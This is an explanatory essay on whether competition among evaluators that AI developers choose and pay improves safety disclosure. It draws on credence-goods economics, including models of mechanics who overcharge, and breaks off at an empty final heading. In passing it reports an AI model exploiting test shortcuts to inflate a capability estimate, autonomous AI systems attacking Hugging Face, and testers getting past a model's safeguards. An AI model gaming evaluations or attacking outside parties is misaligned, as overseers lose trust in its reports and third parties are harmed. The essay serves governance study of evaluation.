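# Does competition among evaluators improve disclosure when AI developers choose and pay the firm that assesses their models?

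## What is being bought when an AI developer pays for an assessment?

Companies that build advanced AI models often let outside organisations examine a model before its release. These evaluators might measure whether the model can help someone plan a cyberattack or make a pathogen, or check the evidence behind the company's safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for any such measuring or checking, and "audit" only for a systematic examination meant to give outsiders assurance. The developer usually picks the evaluator and often offers to pay it, an arrangement called developer-pays for short.

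Under several bills proposed in the United States, the state would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify AI developers against safety outcomes that the state sets. Supporters expect competition to discipline these bodies. But as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out, developers would typically still select and pay their certifiers. The IVOs would therefore be competing for business from the companies they assess.

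Suppose a developer is two months from releasing a model. Evaluator A wants eight weeks and the right to publish its whole report. Evaluator B can finish in three weeks and will let the developer approve anything that is published. The developer hires B. Within two days, B's testers get past the model's safeguards against cyberattack, and they describe this in a draft that the developer reads. The developer then writes its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. It could print the finding in full. It could fix the weakness and write that outside testers helped strengthen the safeguards. Or it could write one line saying that independent experts tested the model. All three accounts would be true, but a reader of the one-line version would not learn that the testers got past the safeguards in two days, or that the developer passed over an evaluator that wanted to publish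 its whole report.

A and B are invented, but the steps are close to ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms. OpenAI invites the assessors, has them sign non-disclosure agreements, offers all of them compensation (some decline), and puts summaries of their work in its system cards. It reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and states that no payment depends on the result. The contract excerpts at the end of the post are stricter than the summary suggests. They classify the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential, and they require written approval before an evaluator publishes anything drawn from an unreleased model. After a model is released, evaluators may publish without approval if they ran the tests independently on the released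 version, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

Four parties have a stake in what the system card ends up containing.

| Party | Chooses the evaluator | Pays | Sees | Bears if the model does damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, and usually the timing and scope too | Yes, in fees, computing or both | The draft, and its own internal tests | Lawsuits, lost customers, lost reputation |
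| Evaluator | No, but can refuse the job | No | Whatever the developer gives it access to | Some loss of reputation, if anyone traces the miss |
| Relying party | No | No | What the developer and evaluator publish | The damage itself |
| Government | Rarely, though a law could have it license or assign evaluators | Only for its own testing institutes | What developers share or the law compels | The cost of the response, and some of the blame |

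A relying party is anyone who acts on an assessment without having commissioned it. Brundage and colleagues list users, insurers, investors and policymakers, so a government can both write the rules for assessments and, through its regulators, rely on the results. Insurers are a useful case because they would stake money on an assessment's results if they had results to rely on. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurance for frontier AI is hard to offer today because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk.

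The people in the last column of the table are not necessarily customers. In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the attack as the background to OpenAI's promise of deeper outside scrutiny. Hugging Face had no say in who tested those systems or how rigorously they were tested.

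A developer that pays for an assessment gets two things. I think it is fair to separate them, and they can conflict.

One thing a developer can buy is a diagnosis for its own use. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it towards misuse to see how dangerous it could become, asked outside assessors to criticise the method, and changed the method on their advice. A harsh evaluator is more useful for this than a gentle one. The other thing a developer can buy is a statement that outsiders will believe. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to have an advantage in procurement, and a developer seeking that advantage benefits most from a favourable result from an evaluator that readers trust.

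### What reaches the public

Disclosure, meaning what reaches relying parties about an assessment, has three parts:

- that the assessment took place
- what the evaluator tested, and how
- the full result

A result is hard to interpret without the middle part. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the budget in a cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured in human working time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting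 shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only the headline figure could not have known whether it included those successes.

Real agreements already treat the three parts differently. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the terms before the work began, so the public knows that the assessment is happening. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The full results go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, another evaluator working inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to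 remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

Competition could improve one part of disclosure and worsen another. Suppose ten developers release models in a year and only one evaluator is in business. Four developers hire it, and three of them publish the full report because the evaluator insists. Then three rivals open, fees drop, and the newcomers let clients decide whether to publish. Now nine developers commission an assessment and mention it in their system cards, but only two publish the full report. The number of publicly known assessments has risen from four to nine, while the number of full reports published has fallen from three to two. These numbers are invented, and the opposite could happen if, for instance, evaluators competed on how well they described their methods while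 developers quietly dropped the assessments that went badly.

Accuracy is a further matter. A developer can publish every page of a report whose author went easy on it.

### Why outsiders cannot judge the work

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying (the colour of a coat), from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only after using them (a restaurant meal). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, for which the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the good was the one needed.

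Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, start from the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and an owner who understands engines may be able to see whether it was broken. Without the part, the owner knows only whether the car now runs. If it does, the mechanic may have done the right job, replaced an engine that needed only an adjustment, or made the adjustment and charged for a new engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a US Department of Transportation survey, cited by the economist Asher Wolinsky in a 1993 model of competing experts, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

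An AI assessment is a credence good for the people who rely on it, and in one respect it is harder to judge than a car repair, because the car owner at least finds out whether the car runs. If a model passes its assessment and a year goes by without a disaster, the evaluator may have tested a safe model thoroughly, barely looked at a model that happened to be safe, or missed a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. Even an accident does not show that the evaluator was careless, since a careful evaluator can miss a rare failure, and the failure may lie outside what the developer asked it to test.

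There is also little other information for judging evaluators. Interviewees in *Audit Cards* (2025), including people who design and write up evaluations, reported that others judge evaluators mostly informally, by impressions of their work and reputation. Many reports also omit how the evaluator was selected.

The developer can judge the assessment much better than the relying party can. It has its own tests to compare with the evaluator's, and it reads the draft before deciding what to publish. It cannot be certain that the evaluator missed nothing, so some of the credence problem remains, but it can tell whether the report is flattering. The analogy with the garage is limited because a car owner who distrusts one mechanic can go to another, while the relying party, who knows as little as the car owner, must accept the developer's choice of evaluator.

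### Rivalry on price, on rigour and on leniency

"Competition" among evaluators can mean at least three things, and arguments about it go wrong when people slide between them.

Evaluators may compete on price, but good testing can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Canal says that to test responsibly for one kind of cyber risk, his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. One AI company dismissed this and suggested that its model could search the open internet instead. A rival evaluator could charge much less by skipping the purchase or by automating tedious work without losing quality, and outsiders couldn't tell which it had done.

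Evaluators may also compete on rigour, by finding problems that others miss. Rigour wins them business only if someone who influences the choice of evaluator values it, such as a developer that wants to know what is wrong with its model or a large customer that ignores assessments from weak firms. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on developers to bring in several evaluators and let them say where their conclusions differ. This would at least make it possible to compare how thorough the evaluators were.

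Evaluators may compete on leniency by softening their findings to win or keep clients. This is called catering, and it can occur even with a single evaluator and a single report. Shopping is when a developer approaches several evaluators, or obtains several results, and uses or publishes only the most favourable. It can bias what the public sees even if every evaluator is honest, provided their results differ.

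Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, illustrates catering with an invented evaluator, Andy, who writes a favourable report because he worries that anything less than a glowing one will cost him a job offer and any invitation to return. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for a ban on payment contingent on findings, and OpenAI says it observes one, but such a ban deals with only part of the problem because the next contract can still depend on the last report. Evaluators who refuse the fee still face some pressure because they need access to the models, and developers decide who gets it and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.

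An evaluator can be lenient without changing its findings, by offering a narrower scope, a longer delay before publication or more freedom to redact. None of these proves leniency by itself. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. There is good reason for this delay when an attacker could use the finding, but it also lets the developer announce the problem and the fix together.

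This makes the developer's choice of B over A hard to interpret. B may be cheaper because it is efficient, or quicker because it does less. The developer may have wanted a quick assessment, an assessor that would disclose little, or both.

### The question, and what would answer it

The question is whether relying parties would get more information, and more accurate information, if developers still selected and paid their evaluators but had more qualified ones to choose from. This information includes whether assessments took place, what the evaluators tested and how, and the full results.

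A theoretical model is relevant to this question if the party being assessed hires the evaluator and the model compares having one evaluator with having several. A model in which the uninformed party hires the evaluator may still be useful, but someone has to show that its result holds when the assessed party does the hiring.

Evidence from other industries is most useful where the number of assessors changed, the method of payment stayed the same, and the assessments could later be checked independently. For example, a bond's rating can be compared with whether the bond defaults, and an inspector can retest a car. Without such a check, a rise in favourable reports could mean either that the products improved or that the assessors became more lenient.

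For AI itself, the most useful record would compare every assessment that developers commissioned with what they published, include the fees, terms and drafts, and track the models for later failures. Counting more evaluators or more published reports would not be enough to show that disclosure had improved, because a developer that shops for a favourable assessment doesn't publish the unfavourable ones.

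## What does Wolinsky's model of competing experts show?

Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, formalized the idea that competition keeps experts honest. In the model, customers have a problem they cannot diagnose, and the experts who diagnose it also sell the cure, so every expert has a reason to exaggerate. The experts are restrained by the customer's ability to go to someone else after hearing bad news. The customer in this model is the uninformed party, like the car owner and unlike the AI developer.

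Dulleck and Kerschbamer later reformulated Wolinsky's model within a more general one. Their version is easier to follow, so the notation below is theirs, with C and c for the two costs.

### The garage

Suppose a car won't start, and its owner doesn't know whether the problem is minor (it needs oil) or major (it needs a new engine).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance that the problem is major | 0.3 |
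| c | Mechanic's cost of a minor repair | $100 |
| C | Mechanic's cost of a major repair | $500 |
| d | Diagnosis cost: what the customer spends, in time and fees, on each mechanic consulted | $50 |

Each mechanic posts a price for a minor repair and a price for a major one. The customer sees everyone's prices for free, picks a mechanic and pays d. The mechanic learns exactly what is wrong and says "minor" or "major". The customer then accepts and pays the posted price, or leaves and pays d again at another mechanic. A major repair fixes either problem, while a minor repair fixes only a minor one. A working car is worth enough that even the major repair is worth buying.

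The mechanics are identical, never make mistakes and can serve any number of cars. All customers face the same h. They also know what each repair costs the mechanic, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption.

A mechanic in this garage could cheat in three ways. The first is undertreatment, which means doing the minor repair when the car needs the major one. The model rules this out by assuming liability, which means that a mechanic is held responsible if the car still doesn't run, and so cannot deliver a repair too small to fix it. The second is installing a new engine in a car that needed oil. No mechanic in the model does this, because it costs the mechanic $500 instead of $100 and the customer can't see the difference. Adding the oil and billing for the engine is much more profitable. This third way is overcharging, and nothing in the model forbids it. Customers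 would be safe from overcharging if they could observe and prove which repair they got, a condition called verifiability, but in this model they can't.

So overcharging is the only fraud left, and the question is whether competition can stop it.

### Why one flat price does not last

There is a simple cure, which is to charge the same for both repairs. A mechanic with a single price gains nothing by lying about the problem. Competition would push that price down to the average cost of a repair:

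c + h(C − c) = 100 + 0.3 × 400 = $220

With one diagnosis, the customer pays $270 in total, the least anyone could pay, because it only just covers the cost of the work.

The flat price works if customers have to stay with the mechanic who diagnoses their car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this condition "commitment". It roughly holds for a fault deep in a gearbox, because the mechanic has to take the gearbox apart to find the fault and may as well fix it then. The flat price is weaker where customers can leave after the diagnosis, because owners with a minor problem pay $120 more than their repair costs the mechanic. This subsidises owners with a major problem, who pay $280 less than theirs costs.

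Now a newcomer posts $150 for a minor repair and $1,000 for a major one. The second price is absurd, and the newcomer means it to be, because no one will pay $1,000 when a flat-price garage down the road will do the job for $220 plus another $50 diagnosis. A customer who tries the newcomer first has a 70% chance of paying $150 and a 30% chance of hearing "major" and moving on. The expected total is

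50 + 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × (50 + 220) = $236

which beats $270, so everyone goes to the newcomer first. The newcomer makes $50 on every minor repair, and could have charged anything up to about $198 without losing the crowd. Meanwhile the flat-price garages see only the cars that the newcomer turned away. Each one costs them $500 to fix and brings in $220. They have to raise their price to $500 or close.

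### Specialists

A market of specialists replaces the flat price. At least two mechanics charge $100 for a minor repair and post a price for major repairs that is too high for anyone to accept (above C + d, or $550). At least two others charge $500 for a major repair and always recommend one. Customers start with one of the $100 mechanics and pay for the repair if the diagnosis is "minor", but if it is "major", they leave and go to one of the $500 mechanics.

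The cheap mechanics diagnose honestly because of their prices. A cheap mechanic who calls a minor problem major loses the customer and earns nothing. One who calls a major problem minor loses money, because liability would force the mechanic to fix a $500 problem for $100. At a price of exactly $100, telling the truth earns nothing either, so the model assumes that a mechanic who would earn the same either way is honest. With a margin of one dollar, the mechanic would earn more by telling the truth.

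The expensive mechanics tell every customer the problem is major, without diagnosing it. In equilibrium they are right, because a cheap mechanic has already screened their customers. An owner with a minor problem who went straight to an expensive mechanic would pay $500 for $100 of work.

Wolinsky pointed to a roughly similar real case, in which backyard garages do small repairs and certified dealers do all kinds. Some customers, presumably those who value their time less, try the backyard garage first.

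The customer's expected total is now

d + (1 − h)c + h(C + d) = 50 + 70 + 165 = $285

This is $15 more than the honest flat price. The extra $15 is hd, the expected cost of a 30% chance of paying for a second $50 diagnosis. No mechanic overcharges or earns a profit, but three in ten customers pay a second mechanic to confirm what the first truthfully told them.

A mechanic who brought back the $220 flat price to undercut the specialists would lose money. Going straight to that garage would cost a customer $270, which is less than $285. But the customer could save more by seeing a cheap specialist first and going to the flat-price garage only with a major problem, which would cost 50 + 70 + 0.3 × 270 = $201 on average. The flat-price garage would again get only the cars that lose it money. To persuade customers to come to it first, it would have to charge less than about $121, when its average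 cost is $220. All the customers would be better off if every garage went back to the flat price, but no garage can bring about that change alone.

#### How cheap a second opinion has to be

All of this depends on d. The newcomer who broke the flat price had to charge little enough for minor repairs to make up for the risk of a second diagnosis. As d rises, the highest price that still attracts customers falls, and at some point it drops below the cost of the repair. That point gives the condition for specialisation:

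d < (1 − h)(C − c)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.7 × 400 = $280. If a diagnosis cost $300, the newcomer would have to charge about $91 for a repair that costs $100 to do, so no one would make the offer. The flat price of $220 then survives, and each customer gets one honest diagnosis.

Near the threshold, a slightly more expensive diagnosis can leave the customer better off. If a diagnosis costs $279, specialists take over and the customer's expected total is about $583. At $281, the flat price holds and the total is $501, about $82 less, because the higher diagnosis cost stops anyone from taking only the easy cases. Cheap second opinions keep specialists honest, but they also undermine the flat price that would make specialists unnecessary.

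The threshold is higher in Wolinsky's own version, where a mechanic can examine a car and then refuse to fix it. No mechanic would then accept $220 for a $500 job, so a flat price would have to be $500. Specialists can undercut $500 much more easily than $220, so the condition loosens to d < (1 − h)(C − c)/h, or about $933 here. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's figure is lower because they assume that whoever agrees to diagnose also agrees to treat.

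The specialised market needs only four mechanics, two of each kind, because two are enough to push a price down to cost. Adding more does not make anyone more honest or lower any price. Wolinsky does use large numbers to show that specialisation is the only equilibrium when there are so many experts that each is negligible. But the cheap mechanics stay honest because the customer can leave, and having more garages helps with that only if it makes leaving easier.

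### Overcharging when prices are rigid

The specialists posted a price so high that customers would refuse it. Suppose a rule prevents this by keeping the price of a major repair between its cost and d above its cost, or $500 to $550. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call such a rule unrealistic and introduce it mainly to reproduce a result from earlier papers. Still, rigid prices do exist. Sülzle and Wambach (2002), in *Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods*, study physicians whose fees an authority sets.

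With the rule in place, mechanics can settle into a pattern where they all sometimes lie. They charge C for a major repair and c + Δ for a minor one, where Δ is a markup. They tell the truth about major problems but call a minor problem major with probability ω. A customer who hears "major" on a first visit accepts with probability α. Otherwise, the customer gets a second opinion and accepts it.

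For this to be stable, neither side can have a clear reason to change. The customer who hears "major" must find a second opinion exactly worth its cost:

d = (C − c − Δ) × (1 − h)ω(1 − ω) / [h + (1 − h)ω]

The first factor is what the customer saves if the second mechanic says "minor". The rest is the probability of that happening. A mechanic looking at a minor problem, for their part, must expect to earn the same from the truth as from the lie:

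Δ = (C − c) × [α + ω(1 − α)] / [1 + ω(1 − α)]

An expert who tells the truth earns Δ for certain, while one who lies earns C − c if the customer accepts the lie and nothing otherwise. The fraction is the probability that the customer accepts.

In the same garage example, 30 of every 100 customers on a first visit have a major problem and are told so. If mechanics overcharge in half of minor cases, 35 of the other 70 are also told they have a major problem. A customer who hears "major" therefore has a 35 in 65 chance of having been lied to, and in that case a second mechanic would correctly call the problem minor half the time. For a second opinion to be worth exactly $50, the customer must save about $186 when the second mechanic is honest, so the price of the minor repair must be about $314 and the markup about $214.

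A mechanic earns $214 by telling the truth and $400 from a successful lie, so customers must accept about 54% of lies for the two to earn the same on average. The overall rate reaches 54% if customers on a first visit accept about 40% of the time, because some customers with minor problems are on their second visit and accept anything.

The same prices also fit another outcome, in which mechanics overcharge in only 23% of minor cases and customers accept on 48% of first visits. The table compares both outcomes with the honest arrangements and breaks down the customer's bill.

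| Arrangement | Customer's expected total | Repairs and one diagnosis | Repeated diagnosis | Mechanics' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price, customer must stay | $270 | $270 | $0 | $0 |
| Specialists | $285 | $270 | $15 | $0 |
| Overcharging in 23% of minor cases | $450 | $270 | $12 | $168 |
| Overcharging in half of minor cases | $485 | $270 | $20 | $195 |

Lying can't disappear from this kind of market. If every mechanic were honest, a second opinion would only repeat the first, and no one would pay $50 for it. Once customers stopped checking, every mechanic would start lying. Fong, Liu and Meng (2018), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, find the same result in a market where experts can lose future business. If none of those experts lied, customers would have no reason to search.

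Making second opinions cheaper can either reduce or increase lying. If the diagnosis cost falls from $50 to $40 while repair prices stay fixed, overcharging falls from 23% to about 14% in one market but rises from 50% to about 64% in the other. A second opinion is most valuable when mechanics lie a moderate amount, because the first diagnosis is probably right if lies are rare, and the second mechanic will probably lie too if they are very common. When checking gets cheaper, the market can therefore settle at either less lying or more. Sülzle and Wambach found a similar split when patients paid a larger share of their own bills, with either less fraud and fewer second opinions or more of both.

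Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a related result in *Search and Competition in Expert Markets*, using a rather different model. Their customers must visit an expert to learn both the diagnosis and the price. Customers can see which treatment they receive, so experts cheat by doing major repairs that aren't needed. Lower search costs can increase both cheating and prices, and every expert becomes honest only when those costs are low enough.

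#### What happens when the rule goes

Even with the rule in place, the overcharging pattern lasts only if customers believe that any mechanic who posts unusual prices will always recommend the major repair. Without the rule, the pattern cannot last, because a mechanic can post a major price above $550, which no customer would accept, and so make a diagnosis of "minor" or "major" believable. In the market with 50% overcharging, that mechanic could charge nearly $386 for a minor repair, while everyone else charges $314, and still attract every first-time customer, because people will pay more for the repair if they can trust the diagnosis. The mechanic would earn about $200 per customer, while two mechanics sharing the old market earned about $98 each.

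Wolinsky thought that overcharging might survive under flexible prices if few enough experts were competing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that in their version it does not survive even with two, because defecting is always profitable. Wolinsky's view therefore gives a reason to have more experts, since adding competitors could end the overcharging, but in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version two are enough, provided they can set their own prices.

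### When a second opinion costs too much

Wolinsky also considered reputation, because some diagnoses are too expensive to buy twice. Customers' search is more likely to discipline experts when diagnosis is cheap, and reputation is more likely to do so when diagnosis is expensive.

Billing differs between the two regimes. According to an earlier version of the paper, Wolinsky (1991), when diagnosis is cheap and accurate, experts tend to give binding estimates in advance, which customers compare. Otherwise, customers tend to get the bill after the work and have to rely on the expert's concern for reputation to keep the bill honest.

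Reputation in Wolinsky's model is limited. As Fong and colleagues describe it, customers live for two periods and, with no public record or word of mouth, judge an expert only by their own past dealings. They let the expert choose the treatment and accept any bill. The expert's incentive to be honest comes from wanting the same customer to return. But a repaired car runs equally well whether or not the bill was honest, so the customer has little to go on except what the expert recommended last time. In Fong and colleagues' own model, by contrast, customers can see an expert's whole public history and can refuse a treatment.

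Mistakes also weaken the case for searching. The garage example assumed that every mechanic diagnoses perfectly, but when experts can be wrong, Wolinsky found that one customer's search harms other customers and tends to raise prices. Baumann and Rasch (2023) study the same problem in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*. They start from the point that a wrong recommendation may come from an uncertain diagnosis rather than fraud, so two mechanics who disagree may both be honest.

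### The fraud that competition leaves behind

Wolinsky published a less encouraging result two years after the 1993 paper. In the working-paper version, *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods* (Wolinsky, 1994), customers again seek several opinions from competing experts, but some fraud remains in equilibrium. The cheaper services sell for more than they cost to provide, despite intense competition. Customers are also worse off than they need to be, even given that experts will always know more than they do.

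The two models differ mainly in how prices are set. In the 1993 model, experts post prices in advance and must honour them, whereas in the later one, expert and customer bargain over the price after they meet. A specialist mechanic can then no longer make a diagnosis believable by committing in advance to a price for engine work that customers would refuse.

The rigid-price garage shows why the markup might fall on the cheap service, even though customers fear the expensive one. The garage sold the major repair at cost and the minor one at a $214 markup. A mechanic who can bill $500 for adding oil needs a reason to admit that the car only needs oil, and the markup provides one. In effect, customers with minor problems pay for an honest diagnosis. If competition pushed the minor price down to $100 while the major price stayed at $500, mechanics would earn nothing by telling the truth, so they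 would all say "major".

Chiu and Karni (2020) reached a stronger conclusion for a competitive market in which customers differ in their patience and search costs, and only they know their own. They found no equilibrium without fraud. Together with Wolinsky's second paper, this suggests that the honest specialists in his 1993 model are a special case. Their honesty depends on prices that are posted, binding and free to see, and on second opinions that are cheap and accurate.

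### What the 1993 model does not compare

Customers in the 1993 paper's model can never verify which service they received, so the paper doesn't compare how competition works with and without verification. The abstract of the 1991 version describes services where customers may see the outcome and still struggle to tell "what the expert actually did and whether it was needed". The model also assumes liability throughout. Wolinsky never states this assumption, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that it is built into the customers' payoffs.

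So the honest specialists appear in a market without verifiability, and they depend on liability. If a cheap mechanic could add oil to a car that needed an engine, take the $100 and face no consequences, the customer could not trust a diagnosis of "minor". Later work compared verifiable and unverifiable services. Dulleck and Kerschbamer recount that the economist Winand Emons did this in 2001 for an expert with no rivals. Their own model also covers competing experts and drops the assumptions one at a time.

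## When does competition keep experts honest, and when does it not?

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's framework, whether competition keeps experts honest depends mainly on whether customers are protected by liability, which rules out undertreatment, and by verifiability, which rules out overcharging. The table shows what competing mechanics do under each combination of these protections, with and without commitment. It uses the same garage example, in which repairs cost the mechanic $100 or $500, 30% of problems are major and a diagnosis costs $50.

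| Protection | Customers must stay | Customers can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only | One price of $220 and an honest diagnosis. Average total $270 | Specialists charge $100 or $500, and some customers pay for two diagnoses. Average total $285 |
| Verifiability only | $100 and $500, with an honest diagnosis. Average total $270 | The same |
| Both | Any of several price pairs that average $220, with an honest diagnosis. Average total $270 | The same, if prices are close enough to cost that no rival can profit by taking only the minor repairs |
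| Neither | $100 for everything, and every car gets the minor repair. Total $150, and 30% of cars still don't run | The same |

Competition does surprisingly little for honesty here. It lowers prices, so owners keep more of the money, but their cars get the same repairs. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to its owner and the town has only one mechanic. With liability alone, that mechanic, like competing mechanics, charges a single price and has no reason to lie, but the price is $950 instead of $220. With neither protection, the lone mechanic does the minor repair on every car, as competing mechanics do, but charges $650 instead of $100.

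Competition does improve repairs when customers differ in their risk of needing a major one. Some car owners may know that their problem is probably minor, while others expect a serious fault. If repairs are verifiable, a lone mechanic earns most by selling honest diagnosis at a high price to the low-risk owners and offering everyone else a cheaper deal in which every car gets a new engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a similar split in computer sales, where warehouses sell a few models cheaply and specialist dealers charge more but give advice. Two mechanics competing on price are enough to end the unnecessary engine replacements, because they push the prices of minor repairs and new engines down to cost.

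### Why equal markups make mechanics honest

Verifiability discourages wrong repairs indirectly, through the markup a mechanic charges, which is the price of a repair minus its cost.

Suppose a mechanic charges $100 for a minor repair and $600 for a new engine. The markup is zero on the repair and $100 on the engine, so the mechanic puts a new engine in every car. Customers can work this out from the posted prices, and they expect to pay $650 including the diagnosis.

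Now suppose the mechanic charges $480 and $880 instead. The markup is $380 on both repairs, so the mechanic gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. The customer's expected total is still $650:

50 + 0.7 × 480 + 0.3 × 880 = $650

But the mechanic's profit per car rises from $100 to $380, because most cars no longer get a $500 engine they don't need. The same argument applies to a mechanic whose markup is higher on the minor repair. That mechanic would leave 30% of cars broken, and customers would pay more if equal markups assured them of a proper repair. Any mechanic with unequal markups can therefore earn more by making them equal, and competition then pushes both markups to zero.

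Unlike the flat price under liability, this arrangement survives when customers can leave. Each repair is priced at its cost, so owners with minor problems don't need to leave to avoid subsidizing owners with major ones. A customer told that the problem is major also has no reason to spend $50 checking, because the mechanic had nothing to gain by saying so.

This result is fragile because it requires the markups to be exactly equal. If a minor repair costs $100 and a major one $499, every car gets the minor repair, and the average customer gains $550 from going to the garage. If the major repair costs $500, the mechanic is honest and the average gain is $730. At $501, every car gets the major repair and the average gain falls to $449. Even at $500, the result depends on mechanics choosing the right repair when both are equally profitable, and on everyone knowing that they will.

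If mechanics are also liable for repairs that don't fix the car, prices can be less precise. Mechanics can no longer do too small a repair, so prices only have to discourage unnecessary engine replacements. Any markup on the minor repair that is at least as large as the markup on the major one does this. Taxi rides are roughly similar. The meter shows the distance and passengers pay when they arrive, so the main fraud left is the detour. A fixed charge plus a low rate per mile makes detours less attractive because the driver would earn more by finding another passenger.

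Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubted that real customers would accept equal markups. Few people would pay a garage the same profit on a fuse as on an engine, and many would complain to their friends about a garage that asked for it. A fully booked garage can charge a larger markup on the engine without gaining a reason to prefer that job, because the engine takes longer to fit. They therefore suggested, half seriously, that customers choose an expert with a long queue.

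### When customers have neither protection

If customers can neither check a repair nor hold anyone responsible for it, an offer of a new engine for $500 is worthless. The mechanic would just add some oil, at a cost of $100, and keep the other $400. Customers expect this, so they treat every repair as a minor one, and competition pushes the price down to $100.

Customers in this market pay $150, the lowest bill in the table, but three in ten leave without a working car. If a working car is worth $1,000, the average customer gains $550 from the visit. When repairs are verifiable, customers pay $270 and gain $730. Going to another garage doesn't help, because every garage makes the same offer.

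The market can also disappear. Customers go to a garage only if the value of a working car, multiplied by the chance that the minor repair will fix it, covers the price and the diagnosis:

(1 − h)v ≥ c + d

Here v is the value of a working car. If 30% of problems are major, v must be at least $214, a condition that is easily met. If 80% were major, v would have to be at least $750. The owner of a $600 car would then not go to a mechanic, even though an honest repair would cost only $470 on average, including diagnosis. If customers couldn't even tell whether the mechanic had done anything, mechanics would do nothing, and the market would fail no matter how much a working car was worth.

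In practice, customers are often only partly protected. An inadequate repair may hold for months, and by then the car might have failed for some other reason. A long guarantee covers that period but gives the owner less reason to look after the car. Verifiability can also be partial, since an owner who gets the old part back may not know whether it came from their car, or whether it is an oil filter or an air filter.

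### What happened in the laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested these predictions on 936 students, who traded in groups of four sellers and four buyers over 16 rounds. Each buyer had an even chance of needing the high-quality service. The low-quality service cost the seller 2 points and the high-quality service cost 6. A service that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. Sellers always knew what the buyer needed, and diagnosis was free.

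The experiment had 16 versions, which switched four conditions on or off: liability, verifiability, competition, and buyers' ability to recognise sellers they had dealt with before. In the versions with competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller. In the others, the computer paired each buyer with one seller at random.

In theory, either protection should have produced full trade and the right service every time. With neither, random pairs should not have traded, while under competition nearly everyone should have traded, but always for the low-quality service. The table shows the results when buyers could not recognise sellers, with the figure for random pairs first in each cell and the figure for competition second.

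| Protection | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gain achieved | Undertreatment | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% → 73% | 18% → 13% | 53% → 73% | 7.08 → 5.35 |
| Verifiability only | 50% → 88% | 16% → 34% | 60% → 53% | 6.44 → 5.19 |
| Liability only | 82% → 99% | 84% → 92% | Impossible | 7.77 → 5.42 |
| Both | 82% → 98% | 81% → 88% | Impossible | 7.46 → 5.44 |

The undertreatment column covers buyers who traded and needed the high-quality service.

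Liability made by far the largest difference. Among random pairs, it raised the share of the possible gain achieved from under a fifth to over four-fifths. Verifiability on its own had no effect in these pairs.

Competition lowered prices by one to two points and brought in more buyers, but without liability many of the extra trades were bad ones. With neither liability nor verifiability, trade rose by more than half but the gain from it did not rise. (The increase in undertreatment in that row could be chance.) Dulleck and colleagues conclude that competition doesn't improve efficiency without liability, but their own figures contain one exception. Under verifiability, the share of the gain rose significantly, from 16% to 34%, though it stayed far below the 92% reached with competition and liability.

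Buyers were slow to protect themselves. Without liability, the average buyer in a random pair earned about 1 point a round and would have earned more by never trading. Buyers who had just received a service too small to solve their problem traded in the next round 32% of the time, compared with 57% for those whose problem had been solved.

Letting buyers recognise sellers helped only in part. When neither protection was in place and buyers and sellers were paired at random, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller, so a public record might have worked better.

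#### Why verifiability failed

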